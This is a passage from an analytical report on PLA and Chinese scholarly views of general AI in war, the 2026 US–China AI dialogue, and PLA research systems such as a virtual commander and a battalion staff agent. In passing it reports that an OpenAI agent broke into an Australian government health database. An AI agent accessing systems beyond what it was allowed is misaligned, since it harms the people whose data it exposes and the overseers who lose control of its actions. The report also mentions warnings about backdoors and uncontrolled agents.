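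Some other PLA authors believe machines will learn to wage war very well. In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025), a colonel in Japan's army, reviewed all the articles on military theory that PLA Daily published in 2023 and found writers who expected AI to take over command in three phases.

1. Commanders use a large language model to look up comparable cases from past wars.
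2. The model drafts reconnaissance plans, fire plans and eventually whole operational plans.
3. AI works throughout planning and combat and dominates decisions on the battlefield.

Those who thought the third phase likely argued that AI had a good chance of surpassing most commanders because it had outscored 90 percent of candidates in the American bar exam and 99 percent in a biology olympiad. Exam scores are poor evidence for that, because an exam gives every candidate the same complete question, with an answer the examiners already know.

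They also cited AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned without human games, and concluded that AI could predict future wars without learning from past ones. This contradicted Rong and Hu. The dispute is about how closely a wargame can match a real war. Hu spent his career building wargames, which may explain why he and Rong were so sure that machines could not get practical knowledge of war, although the essay does not say so. If simulations became accurate enough, Rong and Hu would be wrong even if machines had no data from real battles.

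### AI that upgrades itself

The boldest passages in Takagi's review concern machines that improve themselves. PLA Daily writers predicted that AI would control unmanned weapons, find enemy weaknesses that people had missed, and fight with tactics that defy common sense. It would then upgrade itself rapidly, until existing theories of war could no longer explain what was happening. This goes further than Rong and Hu, who expected AGI to speed up science but did not describe machines redesigning themselves during a war.

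These writers admitted that current AI was only a set of neural network parameters without consciousness or any grasp of cause and effect. They still expected a great deal because, they argued, with enough data and neurons and a sufficiently complex model, changes in quantity could become changes in quality. As proof, they cited ChatGPT, which was trained on far more data than earlier systems and answered almost like a person. The idea that gradual increases lead to sudden leaps is a staple of Marxist philosophy, so any educated party member would recognise it. It also resembles the reasoning of Western engineers who build ever larger models in the hope of new abilities.

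The argument shows that leaps can happen, but not that the next one will produce a better commander. ChatGPT improved at language because its makers had an enormous supply of text. Other PLA Daily writers pointed out that reconnaissance and intercepted communications yield plenty of data, but it is unlabelled and mixed with enemy deception, so more of it may not turn into quality.

Some of the enthusiasts answered such objections with an analogy. Early twentieth-century London had 300,000 horses and a seemingly insoluble manure problem, which vanished when cars replaced carriages. New forms of war, they argued, might likewise make today's military problems irrelevant. The analogy leaves out the opponent, who in war would try to keep those problems from going away.

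Takagi also found a more cautious view that AI could approach human intelligence but would not surpass it until the "technological singularity" arrived, so people would remain "the supreme rulers of the battlefield" for the foreseeable future. This leaves open whether people would keep that role after the singularity.

### How common are these views?

PLA Daily published about 370 articles on military theory in 2023, and 132 of them, a little over a third, discussed intelligentization. Takagi sorted many of these by the use of AI that they recommended:

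- 40 covered military decisions
- 27 covered unmanned weapons
- 14 covered "cognitive domain operations", meaning attempts to influence what people think and feel
- 10 covered situational awareness

Command was the most popular subject by his count, which fits the PLA's reaction to AlphaGo. But he didn't count how many authors expected AI to surpass commanders or to upgrade itself, so those who did could have been a large minority or only two or three people. His choice of year also matters, because officers were writing in the first full year after ChatGPT appeared, when expectations of AI were rising everywhere.

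Takagi concluded that the PLA understands the dangers and limits of AI but is betting on it anyway, hoping to design a new kind of war that its opponents will have to fight on Chinese terms. The first claim is convincing because the warnings are numerous and detailed. The second assumes that the newspaper's writers share one view, but the warnings and the bold predictions could well come from people who disagree with each other.

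Iida Masafumi of Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies reports in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (2022) that PLA writers argue the move from informatized to intelligentized war could be revolutionary, depending on how far AI develops. They assume that AI and human officers will make decisions together, each compensating for the other's weaknesses. In the Japanese version of the study, Iida (2020) adds that people would withdraw from the front to the rear, where they would still decide strategy and command campaigns.

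General AI enters the argument through the phrase "depending on how far AI develops." An officer can endorse intelligentized warfare now, because of drones and target recognition, without saying whether the revolution will be complete. Most of these writers left AI's future development as a condition, but Rong and Hu discussed it.

### Is intelligentized war a new form at all?

Some civilian scholars doubted that AI would bring even a new form of war. Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020), in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* (The Influence of AI Technology on the Form of War and Its Strategic Significance), described current AI as a set of tools that process data according to explicit rules. They analysed an army at three levels and found that AI makes individual units more capable and unmanned ones cheaper, lets units form decentralised networks that are harder to destroy, and speeds up the "Boyd cycle",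 the American officer John Boyd's loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. All three effects improve the system that informatized war already uses, so Jia and Wang predicted an upgrade of the existing form, which they called "informatized war based on intelligent units".

Jia and Wang's conclusion follows from their premise about "explicit rules", which they stated as a fact about the AI of 2020. People do write exact rules for training and running a neural network, but nobody writes the rules that the trained network ends up following, which is why its makers struggle to explain its decisions. "Explicit rules" therefore describes the network's arithmetic much better than its behaviour. A system that could speed up science, as Rong and Hu imagined, would also fall outside all three of Jia and Wang's levels, because it would change which weapons exist as well as how an army uses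 them.

Other civilians used stronger language. Huang Zhong (2020), in *智能武器：国际权力斗争的新动力* (Intelligent Weapons: A New Driving Force in International Power Struggles), wrote that intelligent weapons were bringing "disruptive" change to modern war. Liu Shengxiang and Li Zhihao (2024), in a study of American military strategy, expected wide military use of AI to produce a new form of war. Neither claim depended on AGI, since Huang was writing about weapons that armies had begun to deploy, and Liu and Li about American programmes already under way.

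Official documents do not settle whether intelligentized war is a new form of war. China's 2019 defence white paper said that war was evolving towards informatized war and that intelligentized war was beginning to appear, and it was apparently the first official document to use that term. But no Chinese law or white paper defines it, according to Toyo Keizai's *中国軍が猛進する｢智能化戦争｣と新たに掲げる第3の作戦｢控制戦｣の実態*. The magazine quoted a definition by Li Minghai, a professor at the National Defense University, as the most representative. Li defines intelligentized war as integrated war across land, sea, air, space and the electromagnetic, cyber and cognitive domains, fought with intelligent weapons and matching tactics on the basis of an "internet of things".

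Li's definition does not say how intelligent the weapons must be, so both today's drones and a machine that commands better than any general could satisfy it. This vagueness is convenient for an institution that wants its officers to prepare without agreeing on a forecast, but it also makes the claim that "AI is changing the form of war" almost impossible to refute.

Rong and Hu ended with a bolder and somewhat more testable claim, that AGI's disruption of the concept of war "will far exceed" that of mechanization or informatization. They did not compare it with intelligentization, the stage that PLA theory places after informatization, so it is unclear whether they thought AGI would complete that stage or start another. They also gave no date. In his afterword, Ye Chaoyang compared AI's progress to a journey on which travellers think they have covered 90 percent of the road and find that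 they have barely passed 10.

### PLA writing after the essay

The essay's English translator saw no follow-up to it, and thought that PLA writing in 2025 and 2026 had turned to practical matters such as procurement and the use of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The PLA texts of 2026 discussed below fit that judgement, but they are a small sample. If PLA Daily kept to its 2023 rate, it published nearly 700 articles on military theory between the essay and late November 2026. Officers may also discuss general AI in classified work that outsiders cannot read.

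The closest thing to a sequel is *智能化技术赋能军事理论转化运用* (Intelligent Technology Empowers the Conversion and Application of Military Theory), published in PLA Daily in November 2026. Its title uses 赋能 ("empower"), a word Rong and Hu had objected to as too modest. The introduction describes intelligent technology as reshaping the inner mechanisms of war and opening new space for theory. The article presents AI as a means of putting military theory to use, whereas Rong and Hu had wondered in their last question whether AGI might overturn it.

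A week later Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng (2026), in *理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革* (Understanding the Change in Ways of Thinking in Intelligentized War), argued that machines should find patterns in large volumes of data while people concentrate on strategic judgement and values. They summed this up as "the human brain determines quality, the machine determines quantity". They also argued that commanders should stop looking for the perfect plan, which may change from minute to minute, and choose one that is good enough and adaptable.

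Zhang and Meng went further than Rong and Hu on one point. Commanders used to pass on experience through books and personal instruction, and the best of it was intuition that nobody could put into numbers. Zhang and Meng expected AI systems to mine records of wars, exercises and other operations and make that experience available to everyone. The whole force could then build up and refine the art of command, which would no longer depend on a few geniuses. If they are right, ordinary software can already capture part of the practical knowledge that Rong and Hu placed beyond AGI's reach. But they described no system that has done this, and it is much easier to record what commanders did than why they did it.

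Senior officers were also writing mainly about faster decisions. Dmytro Syzov (2026), reporting for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, described two articles in China Military Science, China's leading defence journal. In one, Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the Army Engineering University, called for the PLA to collect huge amounts of combat data, use algorithms to produce the best plans and automate decisions in real time. He thought cognitive warfare would be the core of advanced combat capability. In the other, a group of military scholars proposed that people and machines work more closely together on decisions. Sun Bolin (2026), writing in a Chinese automation journal, treated AI as a way to strengthen weapons and combat power. All of them were describing what Rong and Hu called enabling, although Zhu's proposal would leave far fewer decisions to humans.

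PLA Daily's writers still disagreed about how far technology changes war by itself. *把握军事智能化发展时与势* (Grasping the Timing and Trend of Military Intelligentization), published in October 2026, opened with Friedrich Engels's remark that once technical advances have a military use, they almost forcibly change the way armies fight, often against their commanders' will. *军规先于算法* (Military Rules Before Algorithms), published three weeks earlier, argued that muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons changed war through changes in organisation, tactics and command as well as through technology.

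The second view poses a problem for Rong and Hu, although it isn't a direct reply to them. If it is correct, even an AGI that invented better weapons would not transform war until an army had reorganised around them, and armies reorganise slowly. Engels's remark suggests that armies may be forced to reorganise. Both could be true, since an army that reorganises late could lose to one that did so early.

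Zhang Xicheng (2026), in *在智能化赛道上奋勇争先* (Striving to Be First on the Intelligentization Track), seems to have held both views at once. He began by claiming that war never evolves at a steady pace and that intelligentization is now pushing it suddenly into a new dimension. But he spent much of the article on more ordinary obstacles. He wrote that some units had received new equipment but still planned by old habits, and that even an advanced intelligent weapon would be a "technological ornament" if its data did not flow and the unit lacked people who understood it. He wanted more realistic training and officers who knew both algorithms and tactics, and he did not mention AGI.

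## How would general AI add to national power, according to Chinese scholars?

Officers who write in PLA Daily mostly ask how AI will change battles, while Chinese scholars of international relations and scientists who advise the government are more interested in how it will change the ranking of states. These scholars and scientists describe four ways AI could add to national power: it could raise scientific and economic output, strengthen the armed forces, let a country set standards that others follow, and influence what people at home and abroad believe. Most of them write about AI broadly, so readers often have to judge for themselves whether an argument would still hold for AGI.

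### Growth, poor countries and standards

Jia and Wang, who argued in 2020 that AI would only upgrade informatized war, conceded at the end of their paper that military capability was just one part of the subject. They wrote that AI also speeds up research in other fields, creates new sources of growth, changes employment and inequality, and alters how governments persuade and mobilise the public. These effects influence one another, so nobody can simply add them up. Jia and Wang called for new ways of studying the effects but did not propose one. Rong and Hu likewise argued that AGI would accelerate science, although they were thinking of weapons.

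Huang, a lecturer at Guangdong University of Foreign Studies, saw the economic gains as a threat as much as an opportunity. He expected AI to widen rich countries' lead over poor ones in wealth and arms, because rich countries have the money, engineers and technology to benefit first. He also thought AI might restore the West's faith in its political system, which the 2008 financial crisis had shaken, and its determination to spread that system. China could win friends by sharing its AI with developing countries, but a misstep could lead Western governments to treat it as a challenger to the existing order, or developing countries to see it as a new colonial power.

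Scholars mention standards less often. Huang observed that the existing ideas about governing intelligent weapons all came from the West, and he wanted China to offer its own and lead the negotiations. Zhu Songchun, the director of BIGAI, has proposed a technical standard called the "Tong Test", which grades a machine's abilities and values using tasks modelled on tests of infant development. He presents it as the first evaluation standard for general AI. If other countries adopted it, Chinese scientists would have a large say in which machines count as general AI. In the article describing the test, he named no laboratory that had adopted it.

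### Zhu Songchun and the struggle over the story

That article, Yuan (2025), in *Song-Chun Zhu*, reports an interview from January 2025. Zhu said that the race for general AI was a contest over technology but "even more so" a struggle for global confidence and control of the narrative. His reasoning runs in a circle:

1. An American-dominated narrative presents big data, computing power and chips as barriers that other countries cannot overcome.
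2. People and companies elsewhere lose confidence, invest cautiously and innovate more slowly.
3. International capital flows to the United States and pays for more research there.
4. The technological gap widens, which makes the narrative look true.

About two weeks later, events gave Zhu some support. A cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed investors, and the American chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day. Share prices had evidently depended in part on a belief about how much computing power AI needs. But DeepSeek's model was a large language model, and Zhu had complained that Chinese companies were wasting money on imitations of Western ones. The episode therefore supports his claim about confidence more than his advice about technology.

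Zhu wanted China to build its own theory of AI and stop reacting to foreign fashions. Yuan's English translator renders the advice as "you do you, and I'll do me", which is milder than the Chinese. The original literally means "you fight your way, I fight mine", a military maxim associated with Mao Zedong. Zhu also urged a strategy of "playing Go", meaning attention to the whole board instead of isolated victories. He favoured machines that learn from small amounts of data and act on values, the approach his institute follows.

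The translation CSET published uses "general purpose AI" for what Zhu wants. According to a translator's note, Chinese writers usually use 通用人工智能 to mean broadly capable AI, not AI that resembles human thinking. Hannas and Chang's reading, "AGI", fits this interview better, because Zhu wants general AI to match human ways of thinking. He says it must be able to complete unlimited tasks, notice for itself what needs doing, and make decisions from its own values.

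He had argued for a national project more bluntly in March 2023, as a member of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body that meets alongside the legislature. He proposed that China treat general AI as today's "two bombs, one satellite", the state programme that gave a poor and isolated China nuclear weapons, missiles and, in 1970, its first satellite. The proposal was a request to the government and does not show that the government agreed.

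The comparison with the atomic bomb programme is a reasonable argument for concentrated effort and patience, but it is less useful as a guide to building AGI. Chinese physicists in the 1950s knew that an atomic bomb was possible because other countries had exploded one, and a test would show at once whether theirs worked. Nobody has yet shown that the kind of mind Zhu describes can be built, and the main test for it is his own. The bomb programme was also an effort to catch up with other countries, whereas Zhu argued in 2025 that China should stop following others.

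### Does AI steady the military balance or upset it?

Jia and Wang disagreed with Huang most sharply about military strength. Jia and Wang treated the American and Chinese armed forces as networks that depend on a few key nodes, such as command centres, radars, air bases and aircraft carriers. Each side can already destroy many of the other's nodes in the western Pacific, and defending them is difficult. A war would quickly leave both networks useless, so neither side has reason to start one. Jia and Wang called this mutual conventional deterrence, and accepted that it is less stable than nuclear deterrence.

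In their account, AI strengthens this deterrence because it helps attackers more than the nodes. Swarms of cheap drones are good at destroying a carrier or a radar station but can't replace one. Drones have limited range, so large countries will still need carriers and airfields, and long-range radar will still need large antennas and a lot of power. Each side can therefore inflict unacceptable losses more easily, which gives both more reason to keep the peace.

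The weak point is how well the side that is hit first can reply. If a surprise attack destroys 80 percent of the enemy's nodes, and the enemy's reply weakens in proportion to its losses, the enemy replies with a fifth of its original strength and destroys only 16 percent of the attacker's nodes.

| Share of nodes a first strike destroys | Attacker's loss if the reply depends on the nodes | Attacker's loss if it does not |
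|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 80% | 16% | 80% |
| 95% | 5% | 95% |

If retaliation depends on the network's nodes, better weapons make striking first less risky and weaken deterrence. They strengthen it only if the victim fires before the strike lands or has forces that can fight without the network. Jia and Wang saw the value of such forces and suggested that, in the long term, swarms might survive the network's collapse and attack what was left of the enemy, including civilian infrastructure. In a footnote, they dismissed theories about the balance between attack and defence as outdated, but their conclusion depends on that balance, as does Rong and Hu's later warning about first strikes.

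Jia and Wang expected AI to change very little about nuclear deterrence. A country trying to escape nuclear retaliation would have to find and destroy the enemy's weapons or shoot down the missiles fired in reply. Better software can't analyse a signal that no sensor has picked up. Drones with ordinary warheads can't break open a hardened silo, and they would struggle to find every mobile launcher in a mountain cave or every submarine at sea. Drones would also be too slow to catch warheads falling from space, so missile defence would still rely on interceptor rockets, which AI would not make cheaper.

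Huang expected almost the opposite. He thought AI could combine data from satellites, drones and radar to locate hidden weapons much faster than people can, which would make a disarming first strike more plausible. A country with better AI might then use nuclear threats to win concessions, while one that was losing might resort to smaller battlefield nuclear weapons. He thought a small nuclear state in a crisis might use its few weapons before it lost them, or pass them to someone else.

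Both papers cite a 2018 report on how AI might affect the risk of nuclear war, by Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Jia and Wang use it to show how hard it is to track nuclear forces, and Huang uses it to discuss the dangers of a crisis. Both papers also cover hypersonic missiles, which fly very fast and can manoeuvre. Jia and Wang argue that these missiles reinforce deterrence because no defence can stop them. Huang worries that they leave no time to check a warning, so governments might hand the launch decision to a machine. He points out that during the Cold War, people caught false alarms by checking again and calling the other side.

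Their underlying disagreement is about whether nuclear forces would survive a first strike. Jia and Wang noted that a country sure it can retaliate doesn't need to launch on warning alone, so it can take time to check. A country that is unsure faces all the pressures Huang described. Jia and Wang were writing about the United States, Russia and China, which have large territories and missile submarines, while Huang's worst cases were smaller states without those advantages. Both views could be right for different countries, although Huang thought the great powers' arsenals were becoming vulnerable too.

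Huang was also gloomier about politics in general. He called a new arms race in intelligent weapons unavoidable because states can't easily tell whether such weapons are for attack or defence, so each would arm in response to the others. He expected Western governments to intervene abroad more often because cheap drones would save money and soldiers' lives. He also thought AI would help them run propaganda and financial campaigns short of war, with China among the targets. He concluded, in line with official optimism, that China's socialist system would let it meet these dangers, but he gave little argument for this.

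### Do these arguments need AI to stay narrow?

Jia and Wang's argument about conventional war depends on AI staying narrow, as they acknowledge fairly openly. They wrote that existing AI cannot evolve directly into general AI, and they described the result of its military use as informatized war plus "specialised intelligence". They also denied that AI could make strategic decisions, arguing that strategic problems have no clear rules and that algorithms find correlations instead of causes. General AI would, by definition, handle such problems at least as well as people do, so their limit on AI's strategic role would no longer hold if it arrived.

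Their nuclear argument is more durable because it rests mostly on distance, speed and the strength of concrete. But some of these limits depend on the number of machines available. Suppose an underwater drone can detect a submarine up to 5 kilometres away on either side and travels at 10 kilometres an hour. It covers 2,400 square kilometres a day, so about 1,500 drones could sweep an area the size of the South China Sea in a day. The submarine would hide, and its navy would hunt the drones, so the real number would be much higher, but Jia and Wang argued elsewhere in the paper that AI makes unmanned weapons cheap. Other limits come from today's equipment. They said that current American radars and infrared satellites might fail to see a Chinese hypersonic missile, but this is little evidence about sensors that AGI might help to design. AGI could also help to hide missiles.

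They did not rule out such surprises. They closed by warning that AI may go a long time without real innovation or suddenly leap forward, and told social scientists to keep an open mind.

Huang didn't mention general AI, but his argument applies to any AI that gives some states better weapons sooner than others, and AGI would probably make that lead larger. His claim about poor countries depends more on the type of AI. It assumes that intelligent weapons will remain expensive to develop and hard to obtain, but he also described how Islamic State built armed drones from commercial parts. If a finished AGI were easy to copy, as Rong and Hu feared, it could narrow the gap in weapons between rich and poor countries while making all of them less safe.

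### One dialogue, two names

The Chinese and American governments have begun to discuss some of these dangers directly. *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), from the state broadcaster's news service 央视新闻, traces the talks to a 2023 summit in San Francisco. Officials first met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November the two presidents agreed that people must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at the White House to hold the next round of talks in November and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents.

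The White House calls its AI dialogue with China the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), while Beijing calls it the China–US Artificial Intelligence Dialogue (中美人工智能对话). According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The account of the September talks by Xinhua, China's state news agency, doesn't support this claim, because it uses the ordinary term 人工智能 throughout.

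On 29 September Trump ordered the US government to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". 央视新闻 quoted his reason, that "artificial" sounds fake. "SI" in American statements therefore covers all AI, including today's chatbots, and not only superintelligence in the technical sense. This could mislead anyone searching Chinese texts, because 超级智能 in a report from late 2026 may just be a translation of Trump's label.

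The choice of name is also related to the contest Zhu described. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump said that Americans had "just invented" SI and led the world in it, Interfax-Ukraine reported. A government that adopted his term would have made that claim harder to dispute. In the same period, the Chinese state media outlet 央视新闻 gave examples of AI going wrong that included an American military system that had mistaken a merchant ship's cargo for nuclear material, and an agent from the American company OpenAI that had broken into an Australian government health database.

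The US and China had overlapping aims for the dialogue. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination against AI security risks and for keeping AI under human control at all times, according to 聯合新聞網's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*, which cited Xinhua. Trump told NBC that they had agreed on the value of some limits "at a minimum". Asked what that meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張涵語 (2026), in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*.

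Bessent gave the most specific account of the result. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he says the two presidents agreed that humans should "always" take part in military decisions that SI makes. He also describes the agreement as covering only "major" military operations, a much narrower promise. Either version would go beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but both come from the American side. The report doesn't mention a formal session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether the November round took place.

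The agreement did not affect the rivalry over chips. Three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Zhu had accepted that general AI needs chips but thought American talk of insurmountable barriers caused much of the damage. The ministry's reaction suggests that Beijing considers the barriers themselves a serious problem.

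## What do PLA researchers build with large models?

Rong and Hu wrote about a machine that does not yet exist, but other researchers in the PLA's universities publish papers on software they have built and tested. Since about 2023, some of that software has used large models. The Chinese term 大模型 ("large model") usually means the kind of network behind a chatbot, but Chinese sources also apply it to other big networks, according to *Artificial Eyes*, a study of AI in Chinese military intelligence by the American security company Recorded Future. A paper on a military "large model" therefore may not describe anything like ChatGPT.

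### RAND's survey of PLA research

In March 2026 RAND published *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues. The team studied more than 100 journal articles, news reports and commentaries from January 2024 to July 2025. The research papers came from 16 journals, some belonging to the PLA and the rest civilian or defence-industry journals where PLA researchers often publish.

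Most of the research aimed to speed up the "kill chain" (杀伤链), the sequence of steps from finding a target to destroying it.

| Step | What the researchers worked on |
|---|---|
| Find | Spotting small targets from drones, identifying radar jamming |
| Classify | Recognising flight patterns, sharpening underwater images |
| Track | Following ships and other moving targets |
| Target | Planning missile trajectories, guiding weapons in the last stage of flight |
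| Predict intent | Telling a reconnaissance drone from an attack drone or a decoy |
| Support command | Planning fire, force deployments and air combat |

Few of these tasks need a large model. One of the cited papers uses a "lightweight", or deliberately small, neural network to identify interference. Other papers cover drone swarms, combining information from different services, and keeping data flowing when communications are poor.

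Studies of weapons far outnumbered studies of logistics, but the logistics work seems to have got further. Wang and colleagues found reports from several regions of units using AI to manage supplies. They found only concepts, with no publicised results, for faster decisions and cooperating machines. That may already be changing, since they cite a Chinese television report from January 2026, after their survey period, on tests at the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) in which one operator controlled more than 200 drones.

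The most serious obstacle in these papers is a shortage of data. Researchers have few real records of complex air combat or underwater conditions, so they propose generating artificial data or designing methods that learn from small samples. As with self-play in wargames, a model trained on artificial data learns any mistakes in the simulator.

PLA authors also worry that officers know too little about AI. The PLA has long complained of "five incapables", meaning officers who struggle to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make decisions, deploy forces or handle surprises. Wang and colleagues think the PLA may turn to more advanced AI to make up for these failings. Other papers and articles warn of hidden backdoors, attacks on computing centres, and software that gives commanders incomplete information.

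The review's account of PLA research doesn't mention AGI, although the team works at RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of Artificial General Intelligence and had good reason to notice it. This is weaker evidence that PLA writers ignore AGI than it seems, because the review also leaves out Rong and Hu's essay, which came out within the survey period in a newspaper the team searched by keyword. The team was studying kill chains and logistics, so its search could easily have missed an essay on the nature of war. It also relied on abstracts where journals did not put full texts online. The review is better evidence about engineers, who mostly present their work as a way to make weapons and decisions faster.

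Wang and colleagues found little PLA writing on uncontrolled AI agents or on how AI might escalate a war, and suggested that these could be blind spots. They acknowledged that classified journals may cover both topics. The PLA has considered escalation before. Jingdong Yuan's *China and AI-Military Integration* (2026) cites several Chinese articles on AI and nuclear risk, including one on strategic stability that PLA Daily published in 2021.

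### The virtual commander

A program from Rong and Hu's own college, the Joint Operations College, sounds closer to their essay. In May 2024 a team there led by the senior engineer Jia Chenxing published a paper on a "virtual commander". The program acts as the top commander in computer wargames involving every branch of the PLA, according to Chen's *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* in the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper.

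Jia's team built the AI commander because a simulated campaign needs someone to command all its ships, aircraft and brigades. CASAWI's *World’s First AI Military Commander Developed and Confined in a Chinese Lab*, a copy of the newspaper's story, quotes the team's complaint that the existing system "suffers from poor simulation experiment results due to the lack of command entities" at that level.

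A human general can fill the post for one exercise but not for a long series of experiments. Testing four landing plans against five enemy responses, with 50 runs of each combination because chance affects every battle, would take 1,000 campaigns. A general who needed a day for each would be busy for nearly three years, while a program could play them all without him.

The program imitates human commanders, including their experience, ways of thinking, personality and flaws, whereas AlphaGo's makers wanted it to play better than anyone. Copying flaws makes sense in a simulator because planners want to know how a battle would go under the generals they actually have. Imitating commanders also fits Hu's view in 2017 that the main difficulty in wargaming was simulating intelligent human behaviour. But a good imitation of a general would not show that machines can command better than generals,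 and Chen reports no score against human officers. He describes a model of a human decision-maker, so the program may not use a large model at all.

The virtual commander has full authority over the simulated force but no authority outside the laboratory. Only the Central Military Commission can mobilise the PLA, under the principle that "the Party commands the gun".

The college's students use more modest tools. *传承抗大精神，锻造智能化尖兵* (科技日报, 2026) describes an exercise in which the opposing "blue" side launched a surprise attack. A decision-support system and a database of tactics, both built at the college, helped the trainees get quickly from reconnaissance reports to a command decision.

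### The battalion staff agent

NUDT's best-publicised system is an AI agent that uses a language model and works as a digital chief of staff for a battalion commander. CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026) traces it to a paper by a team under Bo Huang of NUDT, published on 12 March 2026 in the Chinese journal Command Control and Simulation. The South China Morning Post reported on the paper, and foreign outlets repeated the story in April.

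News accounts describe how the agent works in roughly four steps:

1. A language model reads reports from many sources and combines them with a map that changes as the battle develops.
2. The agent compares the result with military doctrine.
3. It picks out the "critical information requirements", the unknown facts most likely to decide the mission, and ranks them.
4. It proposes a way to find out what is missing.

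In a simulated amphibious landing, the agent detected an enemy armoured battalion on the move as troops advanced inland. It also identified a lack of information about the enemy's reserves, which might be preparing an ambush, and within seconds chose reconnaissance units to find them. La República's *China prueba una IA militar que toma decisiones en combate más rápido* (2026) says that the agent assigned the units itself, but Digi24's *Inteligența artificială militară a Chinei i-a depășit pe comandanții umani* says that it recommended sending them, which would leave the order to the commander.

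This task is close to the one Hu considered the bottleneck in 2017, understanding the battlefield before choosing what to do. The agent's approach to hidden information is also sensible, since in the earlier example of the two valleys, the commander's most useful step would be to find out which valley the enemy was in. But the agent can only use doctrine to find gaps that doctrine leads it to expect, so it would have more trouble anticipating an enemy who kept no reserve or hid one somewhere unusual.

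Huang's team compared the agent with five military experts who averaged 12 years of service and had experience in amphibious warfare research. The news reports give two figures, a 43 percent faster decision cycle and more than 90 percent accuracy in recalling key data under electronic jamming, but both are hard to interpret.

Digi24 first presents the 43 percent as the agent's lead over experienced commanders, then says that the command team acted 43 percent faster "than before". CW Pakistan gives the first version in its headline and the second in the article. If the second is right, the figure measures how much the software helps officers, not how far it outperforms them. The size of the gain is also unclear. A ten-minute cycle would fall to 5.7 minutes if it took 43 percent less time, but to seven minutes if the team worked at 1.43 times its old speed.

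The accuracy figure depends on what the team counted. Recall is the share of relevant items that a system finds, and precision is the share of the items it returns that are relevant. If a battle had ten critical facts and the agent listed 50 facts including all ten, its recall would be 100 percent but its precision would be 20 percent, and the commander would still have to search through the list. La República calls the figure precision, while CW Pakistan says the agent "recalled" the data.

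Neither figure measures whether the landing succeeded. A wrong answer from the agent in seconds could do more harm than an officer taking ten minutes to reach the right one. The comparison group is also small. With only five experts, an equally good agent would still come first about one time in six on a single trial.

The developers admit that the agent has limits. It relies on a commander's past decisions, so it has little to go on when the commander is new, and it may struggle in unprecedented situations. According to DonanımHaber's *Çin, Tayvan simülasyonunda yapay zeka komutanını sınadı*, it has learned only beach operations, and the team has not yet tested it thoroughly in cities or mountains.

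According to CW Pakistan's headline, China has deployed the system, but the reported tests were all simulations. The article itself makes a weaker claim, that the team has built the agent into a command platform "capable of supporting" a battalion. In January 2024 the South China Morning Post used a paper from the same journal to report that a PLA laboratory had connected its AI to commercial language models, including one from the Chinese company Baidu. Baidu's shares fell 11.5 percent in a day. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* argued that the paper was vague and badly written, and that it described no military AI and no experiment on Baidu's model. The virtual commander and the staff agent both became known abroad through the same newspaper and journal, so the details of both are less certain than the headlines suggest.

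### DeepSeek and other borrowed models

Adapting a large model takes far less data and computing power than training one from scratch, and companies release some of their models for free. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC’s Adaptation of Open Source LLM for Military and Security Purposes* reports that Chinese military and security researchers have adapted Llama, a model from the American company Meta. By 2025 they could also use strong Chinese models. Jingdong Yuan lists robot dogs powered by DeepSeek among the PLA's unmanned systems.

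Liu, Ma and Zhang (2026) built a battlefield task-planning system based on DeepSeek-V3. One module stores what has already happened, and another uses a language model to rewrite vague or incomplete questions. The system first draws up an overall plan, then assesses the original tasks and updates them as the situation changes. The abstract describes its planning and instruction-following as "good" but gives no comparison, so it is hard to judge how well the system performs.

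Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write scenarios for combat simulations. Their software looks up templates in a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, and fills in several parts of the scenario at once. The language model then combines the parts. On the team's test set, this approach was faster and more accurate than other methods.

Some institutions build their own models for command. *Aiwu Large Model+*, by Cui, Gao and colleagues, describes a military system called 艾武 (Aiwu). They work at the university of the People's Armed Police, an internal security force that, like the PLA, answers to the Central Military Commission. Cui also co-wrote *Design of large language model application of data middle platform*, by Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026). In one of that paper's sample exchanges, the model lists the usual stages of reaching a command decision as analysing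 the opponent, judging the situation and drawing up a plan. This is textbook material, so the example shows that the model has learned military vocabulary but not that it can command.

The most careful design is for the flight deck of an aircraft carrier, where crews move, refuel and arm aircraft in a small space. *Key technologies and prospects of large models for decision support* proposes a loop in which a large model suggests a plan, other software checks it, and a final step confirms it. The checks include fixed rules, collision detection and simulation. They would be needed however capable the model was, because a persuasive plan can still cause a collision.

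### PLA Daily on the Iran war

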